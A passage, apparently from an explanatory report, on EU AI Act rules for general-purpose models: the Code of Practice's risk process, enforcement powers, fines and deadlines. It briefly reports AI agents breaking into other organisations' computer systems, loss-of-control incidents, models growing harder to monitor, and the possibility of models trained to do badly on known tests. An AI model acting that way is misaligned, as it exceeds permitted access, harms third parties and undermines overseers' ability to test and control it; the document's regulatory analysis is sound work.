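- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from the model's development, release or use;
- document serious incidents and possible corrective measures, and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
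- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

The article doesn't specify which tests to run or how much risk is too much. The Code of Practice's safety and security chapter sets out how a provider should decide both.

### Following the risk of cyberattacks through the Code

Suppose the Toulouse laboratory has signed the Code's safety and security chapter, and one of its concerns is that criminals will use the model to break into computer networks. The test results and limits below are invented, because the Code leaves each provider to choose its own limits.

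The laboratory must adopt a Safety and Security Framework within four weeks of its notification and at least two weeks before release. If it notified on 15 March, the four-week deadline is 12 April. The framework sets out how the laboratory will assess and reduce risks, when it will test the model during training and who is responsible. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy within five business days. The evaluation organisation METR (2025) has published a model framework, drawn mainly from this chapter, that developers can adapt.

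**Identifying the risks.** Every signatory must examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for others. For cyberattacks, the signatory writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. In one, a criminal with few skills uses the model to attack hospitals. In another, an expert group uses it to find unknown flaws in a power grid's software.

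**Setting acceptance levels.** The laboratory must define measurable risk tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. Companies were familiar with this idea before the Code. In METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), every policy in the original 2024 study used capability thresholds. The laboratory's tiers might look like this:

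| Tier | Simulated company networks the model breaks into, out of 20 | What the laboratory will do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Use its ordinary filters |
| 2 | 1 to 4 | Also monitor accounts for signs of an attack |
| 3 | 5 to 14 | Also restrict hacking functions to vetted security firms |
| 4 | 15 or more | Not release the model |

**Evaluating.** In a quick first test, the model breaks into two networks, which would put it in tier 2. But the testers gave it one attempt at each network and no special software. The Code requires tests that bring out what a realistic attacker could achieve, which prevents a provider from lowering its model's tier by testing badly. The laboratory therefore adds common hacking tools and allows 50 attempts. The model then breaks into six networks, which puts it in tier 3.

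Under the Code, qualified outside evaluators must also test the model unless it is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process, or the provider searched early and found nobody suitable. The provider chooses the evaluators and will normally pay them, so they aren't as independent as a public inspector. After release, the provider must also give independent researchers free access to the model so they can look for problems it missed.

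**Deciding whether to release.** The laboratory may release the model only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable, with a safety margin. It blocks the hacking functions for ordinary users and asks the outside testers to try to get around the block. After two weeks, the testers can get the public version to break into three networks, which the laboratory judges acceptable. If the figure had stayed at six, it would have had to improve the block or postpone the release. It must also protect the model's weights from theft by outsiders or its own staff, because a thief could remove the block.

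**Reporting to the AI Office.** By the day of release, the laboratory sends the AI Office a Model Report with its test results, its safeguards, any reports by outside evaluators and its reasons for releasing the model. If it sends an interim version by then, it has up to 15 more business days to send the full report. The laboratory doesn't need the AI Office's approval to release the model. It normally has to update the report at least every six months while the model is among its most capable.

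**Reporting incidents.** The deadlines run from the day the provider learns that its model was involved:

| Harm | First report within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days |

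If the laboratory learns on 4 October that attackers used its model to copy a Belgian hospital's patient records, it has five days, until 9 October, to report the incident. It must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution. The Act's rules for high-risk systems have no equivalent five-day limit.

### How providers' published frameworks compare

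In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) searched public documents from more than a dozen companies for passages relevant to each safety measure in the Code's third draft. For most of the measures, they found passages from at least five companies. This suggests that much of the Code describes practices companies already said they followed. The paper doesn't assess whether any company would comply, and a relevant passage may promise very little.

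*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored what companies promised in 12 frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of any competitor on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could close part of the gap to a full score without new science.

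Those percentages don't measure compliance with the Code, because the criteria come from elsewhere. But the Code also requires signatories to define how much risk they would tolerate and to look for previously unknown risks. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining risk tolerance, often because they used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Most scored close to zero on looking for unknown risks. Seven of the 12 frameworks got no points for internal audit.

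Expert reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) concluded that companies' practices fell short of standards such as the Code and lacked independent oversight, measurable thresholds and clear triggers for safeguards. By the following summer, five large developers had published fuller frameworks, but according to the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), these still sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear rules on who makes decisions.

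eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that none of the nine companies in the index got more than a C+. Mistral and xAI got an F, although both have signed the Code's safety chapter. The institute behind the index campaigns for stricter AI rules, and its grades also cover matters outside the Code, so an F doesn't prove a breach of the Code. But the grades do suggest that signing the chapter is weak evidence of the quality of a company's safety work.

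All these studies rely mainly on what companies make public, while the AI Office gets the unredacted frameworks and Model Reports. A company could have precise limits that it shows only to the regulator, or it could do less than its framework promises. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the effectiveness of such frameworks as uncertain, partly because there are no standardised external audits.

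### Relying on providers' own statements

In November 2026 the campaign groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain sent an open letter to the European Council, which brings together the EU's national leaders. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the signatories argue that the most demanding duties depend on providers' self-declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and evaluation results, and to use all its powers, including fines and removal from the market. They cite dangerous hacking abilities in the latest models and the loss-of-control incidents of 2026.

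In the Toulouse laboratory's case, an official who reads that the public version broke into three networks can't tell from the report whether the testers worked hard or gave up early. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (2026) proposes a public classification of such choices, including what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. Providers could still make their own choices but would have to disclose them. Hungary has gone further and proposed placing EU safety teams inside the laboratories.

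The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* answers the charge that the law makes the EU take companies at their word. According to the document, the AI Office has held technical compliance dialogues with providers since 2025 and can now demand access to a model for its own evaluations. But the letter is mainly about capacity, and the dialogues are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how thorough they are. Providers would have much less reason to exaggerate if the AI Office reran even one or two tests from each report without saying in advance which.

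### Whether the duties are too heavy or too vague

In July 2025 nearly 50 chief executives of large European companies asked for a two-year pause that would have covered the rules for general-purpose models. They complained of "unclear, overlapping" regulation, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. Some scholars agree that the law is unclear. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act makes uncertainty permanent by turning systemic risk into a flexible legal category. Christoph Winter, who edits a legal commentary on these rules, said in an Institute for Law & AI announcement that many of the most important provisions can reasonably be interpreted in more than one way.

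Negotiators of the Act had rejected this criticism in advance. The *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the EU's technology commissioner, says the law is clear on when a model poses systemic risk and on which risks providers must assess, namely those to health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society. This is a good answer for a company unsure which risks to assess, but neither the letter nor the Code's four named risks establish how much risk a company may accept.

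The complaint about the burden is weaker. The duties apply to companies that can afford some of the largest training runs, and most of the Code's measures had precedents in what these companies already published. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) describes how OpenAI presented its existing safety work as in line with the Code. The burden could become a real problem if training gets so cheap that small firms cross the 10²⁵ threshold with models far behind the best. These firms would have to notify the Commission and argue for an exception, so the threshold should rise before that happens.

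Critics who find the rules vague and those who distrust self-declarations both object to letting the provider decide what risk is acceptable. If the Commission set the limits instead, for example at five networks out of 20, it would have trouble justifying five rather than three, and companies could train their models to do badly on a test they knew in advance.

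## Who enforces the Act, and with what penalties

The AI Act divides enforcement between national authorities and the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and national authorities supervise most AI systems. As the main exception, the AI Office alone supervises many of the systems that large technology companies build on their own models or run on their own platforms.

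### National authorities

Each member state must appoint one or more market surveillance authorities, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* page. Several appointed theirs late. ADAPT Centre's database *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* lists 72 bodies with a role in supervising or enforcing the Act across the 27 member states, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway.

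There are so many partly because the Act relies on regulators that already know a sector. The table applies the rules on the European Commission's *Article 74* page, and those on the AI Office, to some cases:

| Case | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| The Dublin company's CV-sorting tool, built on another company's model | A national market surveillance authority |
| An AI safety component in a lift | Normally the authority that already inspects lifts |
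| A bank's use of AI to score loan applicants | The national financial supervisor |
| Police software that searches recorded footage for faces | The data protection authority, or another body that is equally independent |
| A hiring tool that an EU agency uses | The European Data Protection Supervisor |
| A general-purpose model | The AI Office |
| A chatbot from the company that made its model | The AI Office |

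Two authorities can supervise the same product. The Porto firm that sells credit-scoring software isn't a financial institution, so it answers to an ordinary market surveillance authority, while the banks that use its software answer to their financial supervisor. If the software turns out to be unfair to women, the two authorities will have to coordinate.

National authorities can demand a high-risk system's documentation and its training, validation and test data, through remote access if necessary. They can get the source code only if they need it to assess conformity and other checks have proved insufficient. They can also order a provider to correct or withdraw a system.

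Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can also use this information. Under the EU's 2026 amendment, they request it from the market surveillance authority, which must get it from the provider or deployer if necessary. An equality body investigating a hiring tool can therefore see the provider's bias tests without having to persuade the provider to share them.

The AI Board coordinates this work but can't overrule a national authority. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) cites researchers who describe the Board's tasks as limited to advice and coordination.

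### Systems that only the AI Office supervises

The 2024 Act let the AI Office supervise an AI system if the same provider had developed the underlying general-purpose model. The 2026 amendment made this authority exclusive and extended it to systems whose developer belongs to the same corporate group as the model's developer. It also added AI systems that are, or are part of, very large online platforms or search engines, which the EU designates under the Digital Services Act because of their reach.

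National authorities keep some systems even if the same company made the model:

- AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices;
- systems for critical infrastructure;
- systems that financial institutions provide in connection with their financial services;
- systems for the administration of justice.

The amendment also mentions systems provided by police and border authorities, but only if they fall under Article 74(6), which deals solely with financial institutions. This looks like a drafting mistake, though it will rarely matter because few police forces train their own general-purpose models.

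None of these exceptions applies to AI in very large platforms and search engines. Oversight of these systems starts with the risk assessments and audits that the Digital Services Act requires, but the AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act.

The AI Office has authority over providers, but over deployers only if they are also the provider or belong to the same group as the provider. If a town buys an office assistant from the company that trained its underlying model, the AI Office supervises the company and a national authority supervises the town. If the town then sets up the assistant to judge benefit claims, the town becomes the provider of a new high-risk system. The national authority supervises that system too, because the town didn't make the model.

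A national authority that suspects a breach by a company under the AI Office's supervision can't open its own case. It has to send the AI Office a reasoned request, and the Office has four months to say whether it will act. The Office may decline as long as it gives reasons, and the amendment doesn't let the national authority take over.

Without central supervision, a search engine that operates in 27 countries would face 27 interpretations of the same rules, and few national authorities could afford experts on the largest models. But if the AI Office is too busy or too cautious to act, nobody else can enforce the AI Act against a provider it supervises.

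### How the Commission can act against a model provider

Only the Commission can enforce the rules for general-purpose models. Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission's powers apply wherever the provider has its headquarters.

Suppose the Toulouse laboratory reports that the public version of its model can break into only three of 20 test networks, and the AI Office doubts the figure. The case could develop like this:

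1. The AI Office discusses the tests with the laboratory. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls such technical dialogues "a first tool of choice".
2. It formally requests the complete test records. Under the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline and the fines for a false or incomplete answer.
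3. If the records don't settle the matter, the AI Office consults the AI Board and tests the model itself or appoints independent experts. The European Commission's *Article 92* page allows it to request access through a programming interface or to the source code.
4. The experts break into nine networks. If this raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require the laboratory to reduce the risk. The laboratory may instead offer commitments, such as limiting the hacking functions to vetted customers, and the Commission can make them binding.
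5. If that isn't enough, the Commission can require the laboratory to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.
6. The Commission can fine the laboratory if it broke the rules intentionally or negligently. It must first send its preliminary findings and hear the laboratory's response.

The Commission doesn't have to follow every step. It can fine a provider just for failing to answer an information request. It can also evaluate a model for systemic risk without first showing that the provider's documents are insufficient, in particular after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission must carry out an evaluation before it orders measures against a systemic risk, but a restriction or recall need only be necessary and appropriate. A court might well expect an evaluation in both cases, since it would be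 odd if the Commission could recall a model on less evidence than it needs to demand a better filter.

Practical rules for evaluations and fines have been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page. Under this European Commission regulation, a decision requesting access can set minimum technical requirements, including for speed. A slow connection is of little use to testers who need thousands of attempts to find a weakness.

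A recall also has a practical limit, because it can't reach downloaded copies of a model whose weights are public.

### Stronger powers over systems

Articles 75a to 75d, which the 2026 amendment added, govern the AI Office's powers over the systems it supervises. In several respects these powers go further than those over models:

| | General-purpose models | Systems under the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
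| Information | Formal request | Simple request, which the company may decline, or a binding decision |
| Testing | Evaluation through a programming interface or source code | Access to the system and its data, and to source code as a last resort |
| On-site inspections | No specific power | Yes, at premises in the EU |
| Binding commitments | For measures against systemic risk | For any duty under the Act |
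| Restriction or recall | Yes | Yes, after notifying the national authority |
| Daily penalties | No specific power | Up to 5% of average daily turnover |

During an inspection, officials may copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If national law requires a judge's permission, the judge may check whether the inspection is arbitrary or excessive, but not whether it is necessary. Only the EU's Court of Justice can review the legality of the AI Office's decision. Inspections are limited to premises in the EU, so officials couldn't search a laboratory's head office in San Francisco.

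The daily penalties are meant to force a company to cooperate, for example by answering a binding information request. A company with €2 billion in annual turnover takes in about €5.5 million a day, so at 5% of daily turnover it would pay up to €274,000 for each day of delay, or €8.2 million for 30 days. The amendment's wording could also mean 5% of annual turnover per day, but lawmakers can hardly have intended that, because this company would then pay up to €100 million a day.

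The AI Office can also make a company that broke the rules pay the full cost of the investigation. The Office must publish its decisions on fines, breaches and binding commitments, including the company's name.

*EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes the draft procedural rules for these cases, which the Commission published on 12 October 2026. A company under investigation could see the evidence against it, but only through outside advisers, because the file may contain other companies' secrets. Any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year limit on imposing fines, up to a maximum of ten years. If a breach ended on 1 March 2027 and the AI Office took one of these steps on 1 February 2030, it could impose a fine until 1 February 2035. Without that step, its power would expire in March 2032. The consultation closed on 9 November, and the Commission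 planned to adopt the rules before the end of the year.

### The maximum fines for three companies

Article 99, which the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter XII* page reproduces with the 2026 changes, sets three ceilings for fines on companies that provide or use AI systems:

- €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for banned practices;
- €15 million or 3% for breaches of most other duties, including those on high-risk systems and transparency;
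- €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities or notified bodies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

The higher of the two figures applies to large companies, while the lower one always applies to small and medium-sized enterprises. The 2026 amendment extended this relief to small mid-caps in Article 99(6a), except for fines over banned practices.

Fines for providers of general-purpose models have a separate ceiling of €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Article 101* page includes no relief for smaller companies.

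The table works out the ceilings for a large company, a software firm with 60 employees and a mid-cap with 600:

| Breach | Large company, €2 billion turnover | Small firm, €8 million turnover | Mid-cap, €120 million turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practice | €140 million | €560,000 | €35 million |
| High-risk or transparency duties | €60 million | €240,000 | €3.6 million |
| Misleading information | €20 million | €80,000 | €1.2 million |
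| Duties of a model provider | €60 million | €15 million | €15 million |

For a banned practice, the mid-cap faces a maximum fine of €35 million, or 29% of its turnover, because that is higher than 7% of its turnover (€8.4 million). The maximum also jumps when a company outgrows the small-firm category. A medium-sized enterprise with €50 million in turnover risks at most €3.5 million for a banned practice. If it hires enough people to become a mid-cap, it risks up to €35 million, even if its turnover stays the same.

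A gradual increase would have made more sense. Lawmakers may have wanted to show no leniency on banned practices, but that doesn't explain why they kept the relief for small firms.

The maximum fine in the last row is harsher still. If the small firm trained a general-purpose model and failed to publish a summary of its training data, it could formally be fined up to nearly twice its annual turnover. The Commission is very unlikely to go that far, because fines must be proportionate.

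These figures are maximums. When setting a fine under Article 99, authorities consider how serious the breach was, how many people it harmed, whether the company acted deliberately, whether it cooperated and whether other authorities have already fined it for the same conduct. A company that reports its own mistake and compensates the people affected should therefore pay much less than one that conceals it.

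Article 99 sets no maximum fine for breaches of the duties on AI literacy, fundamental rights impact assessments and explanations, so each member state sets its own penalties for them. But the AI Office can apply the 3% ceiling to any duty that Article 99 doesn't list. A large platform that gives its staff no AI training could therefore face a heavier fine than an ordinary employer that also gives none.

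Member states also decide whether and how heavily authorities can fine public bodies. The town with the benefits tool might pay nothing in one country and a substantial fine in another, but authorities in either country could order it to stop using the tool.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Enforcement of the bans and transparency duties began on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office's powers over model providers took effect the same day, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Most enforcement that has become public since then concerns models.

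The AI Office's first formal requests, dated 24 August, were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler, whose company represents model providers in the EU. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions.

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed to Euractiv that the Commission had sent questions to some developers of the most advanced models, but she did not name them (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The Commission asked how they prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitor models after release. Other developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

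The Commission also asked more than 30 developers how they comply with EU copyright rules. These companies hadn't published a summary of their training data or hadn't answered earlier informal questions.

Euractiv reports that if a company doesn't answer a first request, the Commission can send a second and then impose a fine. Article 91 doesn't require a second request, so the Commission seems to be giving model providers the same kind of warning that Article 75a sets out for systems.

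The Commission's tone then sharpened. During the summer, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' computer systems. On 11 September a Commission spokesperson said that "the AI Act is fully enforced" and mentioned the power to recall models, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

In October dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from both companies after the incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) followed on 14 October. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises the Euronews report as saying that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntarily provided documents insufficient. It is unclear whether these requests were new. The subjects Virkkunen listed in October closely match those of August,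 so the reports may partly describe the same letters.

In a later round of requests in November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. According to Uuk, it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in their risk assessment and security. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

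By 6 December the Commission was assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month. The Commission doesn't appear to have fined a model provider or restricted a model under the Act so far.

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. One possible defence is the Act's exemption for research and testing before release. But that exemption excludes real-world tests, and an agent that breaks into another organisation's system is arguably being tested in the real world. If the model was already on sale, its provider also had to assess and reduce the systemic risks of developing it. The defence is therefore strongest for a model that the company hadn't yet released anywhere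 in the EU.

### Whether the AI Office has enough capacity

The AI Office has to check the documentation, copyright policies and safety work of every model provider. It also supervises AI in the largest platforms, receives incident reports and answers requests from national authorities. Once the high-risk rules apply, it will also arrange outside assessments of some biometric systems. The 2026 amendment added many of these duties.

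The amendment also requires the EU to give the AI Office "adequate resources", but leaves the amount to the ordinary budget process. The recitals call for enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but don't give a number. Neither the amendment nor the Commission's August announcement says how many people the AI Office employs, so outsiders can't easily judge whether it has enough staff for its tasks.

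The AI Office has outside help. The Act's 60-member scientific panel advises it and the national authorities. Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, is the Office's lead scientific adviser and supports its work on testing models. The Office can also hire experts for evaluations and ask national authorities to carry out inspections. Employees of AI companies can report violations through a confidential whistleblower tool. This could be especially valuable because they may know about failed tests that a company left out of its report.

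Outside experts can run a test, but permanent staff have to decide what to test, notice when a company's answer is evasive and defend the result in court. The largest developers can assign more people to a single case than the AI Office may be able to spare. Charging companies for investigations will help only a little, because the amendment allows it only for AI systems and only after a breach. The charges won't fund routine evaluations of models.

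The AI Office will therefore have to set priorities. Before the Office's powers took effect, Borak expected it to start with problems common to all model providers, such as safety and security (*AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts*, 2026). The August requests largely fit that expectation. This order is sensible because a stolen or uncontrollable model could do far more damage than an incomplete training summary.

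The record so far doesn't show whether the AI Office can handle a difficult case. Sending questions takes few people, and a careful regulator would start there even with plenty of staff. An independent evaluation of an advanced model would be a much better test, because the AI Office would have to find weaknesses that the developer had missed or not reported.

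## Working out which deadline applies

The AI Act's duties start on different dates. For example, the European Commission can already fine the maker of a language model, but no authority can yet use the Act to fine a company for selling an untested hiring tool. A company's deadline depends on which duty is involved and when its system or model first reached the EU market. Article 113 sets the general dates, and Article 111 has separate rules for older systems and models.

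The European Union's 2026 amendment changed some of these dates, mainly because standards and national authorities were late:

| Applies from | What | Date in the 2024 Act | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy and the original eight bans | Same | None |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models; rules on notified bodies, authorities and most penalties | Same | None |
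| 27 July 2026 | Articles 102 to 110, which amend other EU laws | 2 August 2026 | 6 days earlier |
| 2 August 2026 | Everything without a date of its own, including the transparency duties and fines for model providers | Same | None |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI for non-consensual intimate material and child sexual abuse material | Not in the Act | New |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking of output by generators on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 4 months later |
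| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models on the market before 2 August 2025 | Same | None |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses | 2 August 2026 | 16 months later |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for products | 2 August 2027 | 12 months later |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk rules for older systems intended for public authorities | Same | None |
| 31 December 2030 | Compliance of older AI components in the EU's large databases, such as those for visas and asylum | Same | None |

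The gap between the two sets of high-risk rules has shrunk from a year to eight months. A system that is high-risk under both sets presumably has to meet the earlier date. Companies can mostly ignore the row for 27 July 2026. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Articles 102 to 109 require the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes rules for products such as cars and aircraft.

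The amendment postponed only the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. The section on conformity assessment and registration has formally applied since 2 August 2026, and so have the rules on reporting serious incidents. Neither has any practical effect yet, because the postponed sections include Article 6, and without it no system is legally high-risk.

### Four months to start marking AI content

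The final text gives older generators four months to meet the marking requirement, from 2 August to 2 December 2026, but some published accounts differ. Agent Liability EU, which described the amendment while it was still a proposal, gives six months, until 2 February 2027. FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act's Article 50 Transparency Guidelines* has the right end date but calls the period three months. The six-month error is more dangerous because a company that still relies on it is already in breach.

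The grace period covers only the provider's duty to mark output. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the provider of an older system that both chats and generates images could leave the images unmarked until December, but had to make sure from 2 August that users knew they were talking to a machine.

Nobody has to mark images generated before 2 August 2026. For text on matters of public interest, the date of publication also counts. If a company generated an article about vaccines in July and published it in September without human review, the article needs a label. A deepfake generated in July apparently doesn't need one, even if it first appears in September, though the Commission encourages companies to label it.

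### High-risk systems already on sale

Under Article 111(2), a system already on the market or in service when the high-risk rules began doesn't have to meet them unless its design changes significantly afterwards. This exemption has no end date for systems that aren't intended for public authorities.

The original text of Article 111 set a single cut-off of 2 August 2026. The amended text refers to "the date of application of Chapter III", but that chapter has several dates of application. The only sensible reading is that the cut-off is the date when the high-risk rules begin to apply to the kind of system concerned, which is 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products.

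Under Recital 39 of the amendment, one unit on the market is enough for the exemption. If the Dublin company sold a single licence for its CV-sorting tool on 1 December 2027 and 400 more in 2029, all 401 would be exempt as long as the design stayed the same. This is generous, because EU product law normally goes by the date each unit reaches the market. The rule also gives companies a reason to release early, which critics of the amendment object to. The first sale must have been lawful, so a tool that broke one of the bans wouldn't qualify.

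The exemption covers deployers too. A retailer that buys the unchanged tool in 2029 doesn't have to follow the Act's rules on oversight and logs, or tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system. Article 111(2) is worded so broadly that it seems to exempt these systems from the whole Act apart from the bans. But in a footnote to its transparency guidelines, the European Commission reads it as exempting them only from the high-risk duties, so the transparency duties still apply. It is less clear whether a rejected applicant could demand an explanation under Article 86, which is outside the high-risk chapter but covers only high-risk systems.

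Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nothing about them has changed. This date was already in the 2024 Act, but it is often mistaken for a concession made in 2026, perhaps because the amendment reprints it in the new paragraph. The European Commission's *Recital 177* page gives public accountability as the original reason for the date. The amendment reduced the time authorities can keep using an older listed system after the high-risk rules begin, from four years to two years and eight months.

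The end-2030 deadline applies only to database components that entered service before 2 August 2027, and the amendment didn't change that cut-off. A component that enters service in September 2027 would probably fall under the rule for public authorities instead and have to comply five months earlier than an older one.

### Five cases

Suppose the Dublin company first sold its tool in September 2026 and never changes it. Recruitment is a listed use, so the high-risk rules begin to apply on 2 December 2027. Because the tool was on sale before then, neither the company nor a private employer that uses it ever has to meet those rules.

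If the company intends the same tool for town halls, the deadline is 2 August 2030. A town that signs a five-year contract in 2028 should get a written promise that the tool will comply by the deadline, because the town has its own duties from that date and depends on the company for the conformity assessment. The Act has no rule for a tool that the company sells to both towns and private employers. The company could keep an old version for the employers, but maintaining two versions may cost more than the exemption saves.

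In March 2029 another company launches medical software that reads X-rays and needs a notified body's assessment under device law. The high-risk rules for products will have applied since 2 August 2028, so the software must comply before the first sale. Some guidance still gives the old date of 2 August 2027, including OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6*, a summary of an official FAQ on AI in medical devices. If the company had launched the software in July 2028, it would have been exempt from the AI Act's high-risk rules, though not from device law. It would then have had to check each update under both laws, because a significant change under device law isn't automatically one under the AI Act.

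A laboratory that released a general-purpose model in March 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to meet the duties for model providers. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) also lists this date. The deadline applies even if the laboratory leaves the model unchanged, because older models get only a delay. The delay covers only that model, so if the laboratory released a new one in October 2025, it had to meet the duties for the new model from the day of release.

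The last case is an image generator that reached the EU market in May 2026. Its provider had until 2 December 2026 to start marking images. The ban on non-consensual intimate material took effect the same day and has no exemption for older generators, so the provider also needed adequate safeguards by then. An advertising agency that made a deepfake with the generator in October had to label it, since the grace period doesn't cover deployers. If the provider had released the generator on 3 August instead, it would have had to mark images from the first day.

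### Software that changes every week

Few companies leave their software unchanged for years, so the value of the exemption for high-risk systems depends on what counts as a significant change. Recital 39 is inconsistent because it first limits the exemption to systems whose design "remains unchanged", then mentions only a "significant change" as ending it. The article itself uses "significant", so an ordinary bug fix should not end the exemption.

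Under Recital 177 of the 2024 Act, a significant change is equivalent in substance to a substantial modification, which requires a new conformity assessment. The test for substantial modification is hard to apply to exempt systems because it compares a system with its first conformity assessment, which an exempt system may never have had. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, describes a similar problem with general-purpose assistants, which also lack an assessed starting point. The German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte argues in *Special regime for high-risk AI legacy systems*, written before the amendment, that the two tests aren't identical, because the exemption depends specifically on the system's original design.

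A workable substitute is to ask whether an update creates a new risk or makes an existing one worse. EU product law treats software updates in a similar way. For the Dublin company's tool, the answers after 2 December 2027 might be as follows. Several of the changes come from Schnurr's examples, but the paper leaves most of them open.

| Update | Does the exemption end? |
|---|---|
| A security patch or a new menu | No |
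| Retraining on recent applications of the same kind, with stable results for all groups | Probably not |
| An employer lowers the shortlist cut-off in settings that the tool already had | Probably not, though more or fewer people may be rejected |
| The company replaces the underlying language model, and the rankings change markedly | Probably |
| The company adds an analysis of applicants' video recordings | Almost certainly |

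Small updates can also add up. Suppose the tool retrains weekly, and each update widens the gap between the shares of men and women it shortlists by 0.1 percentage points. No single update looks significant, but after a year the gap is 5.2 points wider. Schnurr wants routine updates to stay outside the rules on substantial modification, but suggests that the AI Office consider a periodic check on their combined effect. The suggestion is more notable because the paper belongs to a series that had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in lenient treatment of updates. Article 111 arguably supports such a check, because it refers to significant changes since the cut-off date, not since the previous version.

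The company therefore needs a good record of the tool as it was on 1 December 2027. SRD Rechtsanwälte recommends documenting the types of data, the decision thresholds, the technical setup and the training methods, and keeping anonymised sample inputs. The samples may be the most useful part, because the company could run the same 1,000 CVs through the tool every month and compare the shortlists with the originals. If a third of the names had changed, the company would have trouble arguing that the updates were minor.

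In June 2026 the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. Without them, a company that updates its tool every week shouldn't count on keeping the exemption for long. Neither Article 111 nor the recital gives the company extra time after a significant change, so it would have to finish the conformity assessment before releasing the update. It may not be able to choose when that change happens, because the supplier of the underlying language model could retire the old version.

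## Why standards, guidance and national authorities were late

Under the original timetable, providers of high-risk systems should have had a full set of European standards more than a year before the rules began in August 2026. In August 2026, they still had none they could rely on. The first gained legal effect on 14 October 2026, and the others were still in development that month, according to the European Parliament briefing. Guidelines and national authorities were also late, but the missing standards are the hardest problem to fix quickly because so many organisations have to agree on each text.

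### How a harmonised standard comes about

CEN, the European Committee for Standardisation, and CENELEC, its counterpart for electrical technology, write the standards for the AI Act. Both are private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries, some outside the EU. In 2021 they set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, whose working groups draft the standards. The table shows the progress of EN 18286, the standard on quality management.

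| Step | What happens | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The Commission asks for standards on certain legal requirements and sets a deadline | May 2023, revised in June 2025 |
| Drafting | Experts write a text and negotiate until they reach consensus | Members approved the project in October 2024 |
| Public enquiry | National bodies collect comments and vote on the draft | 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026 |
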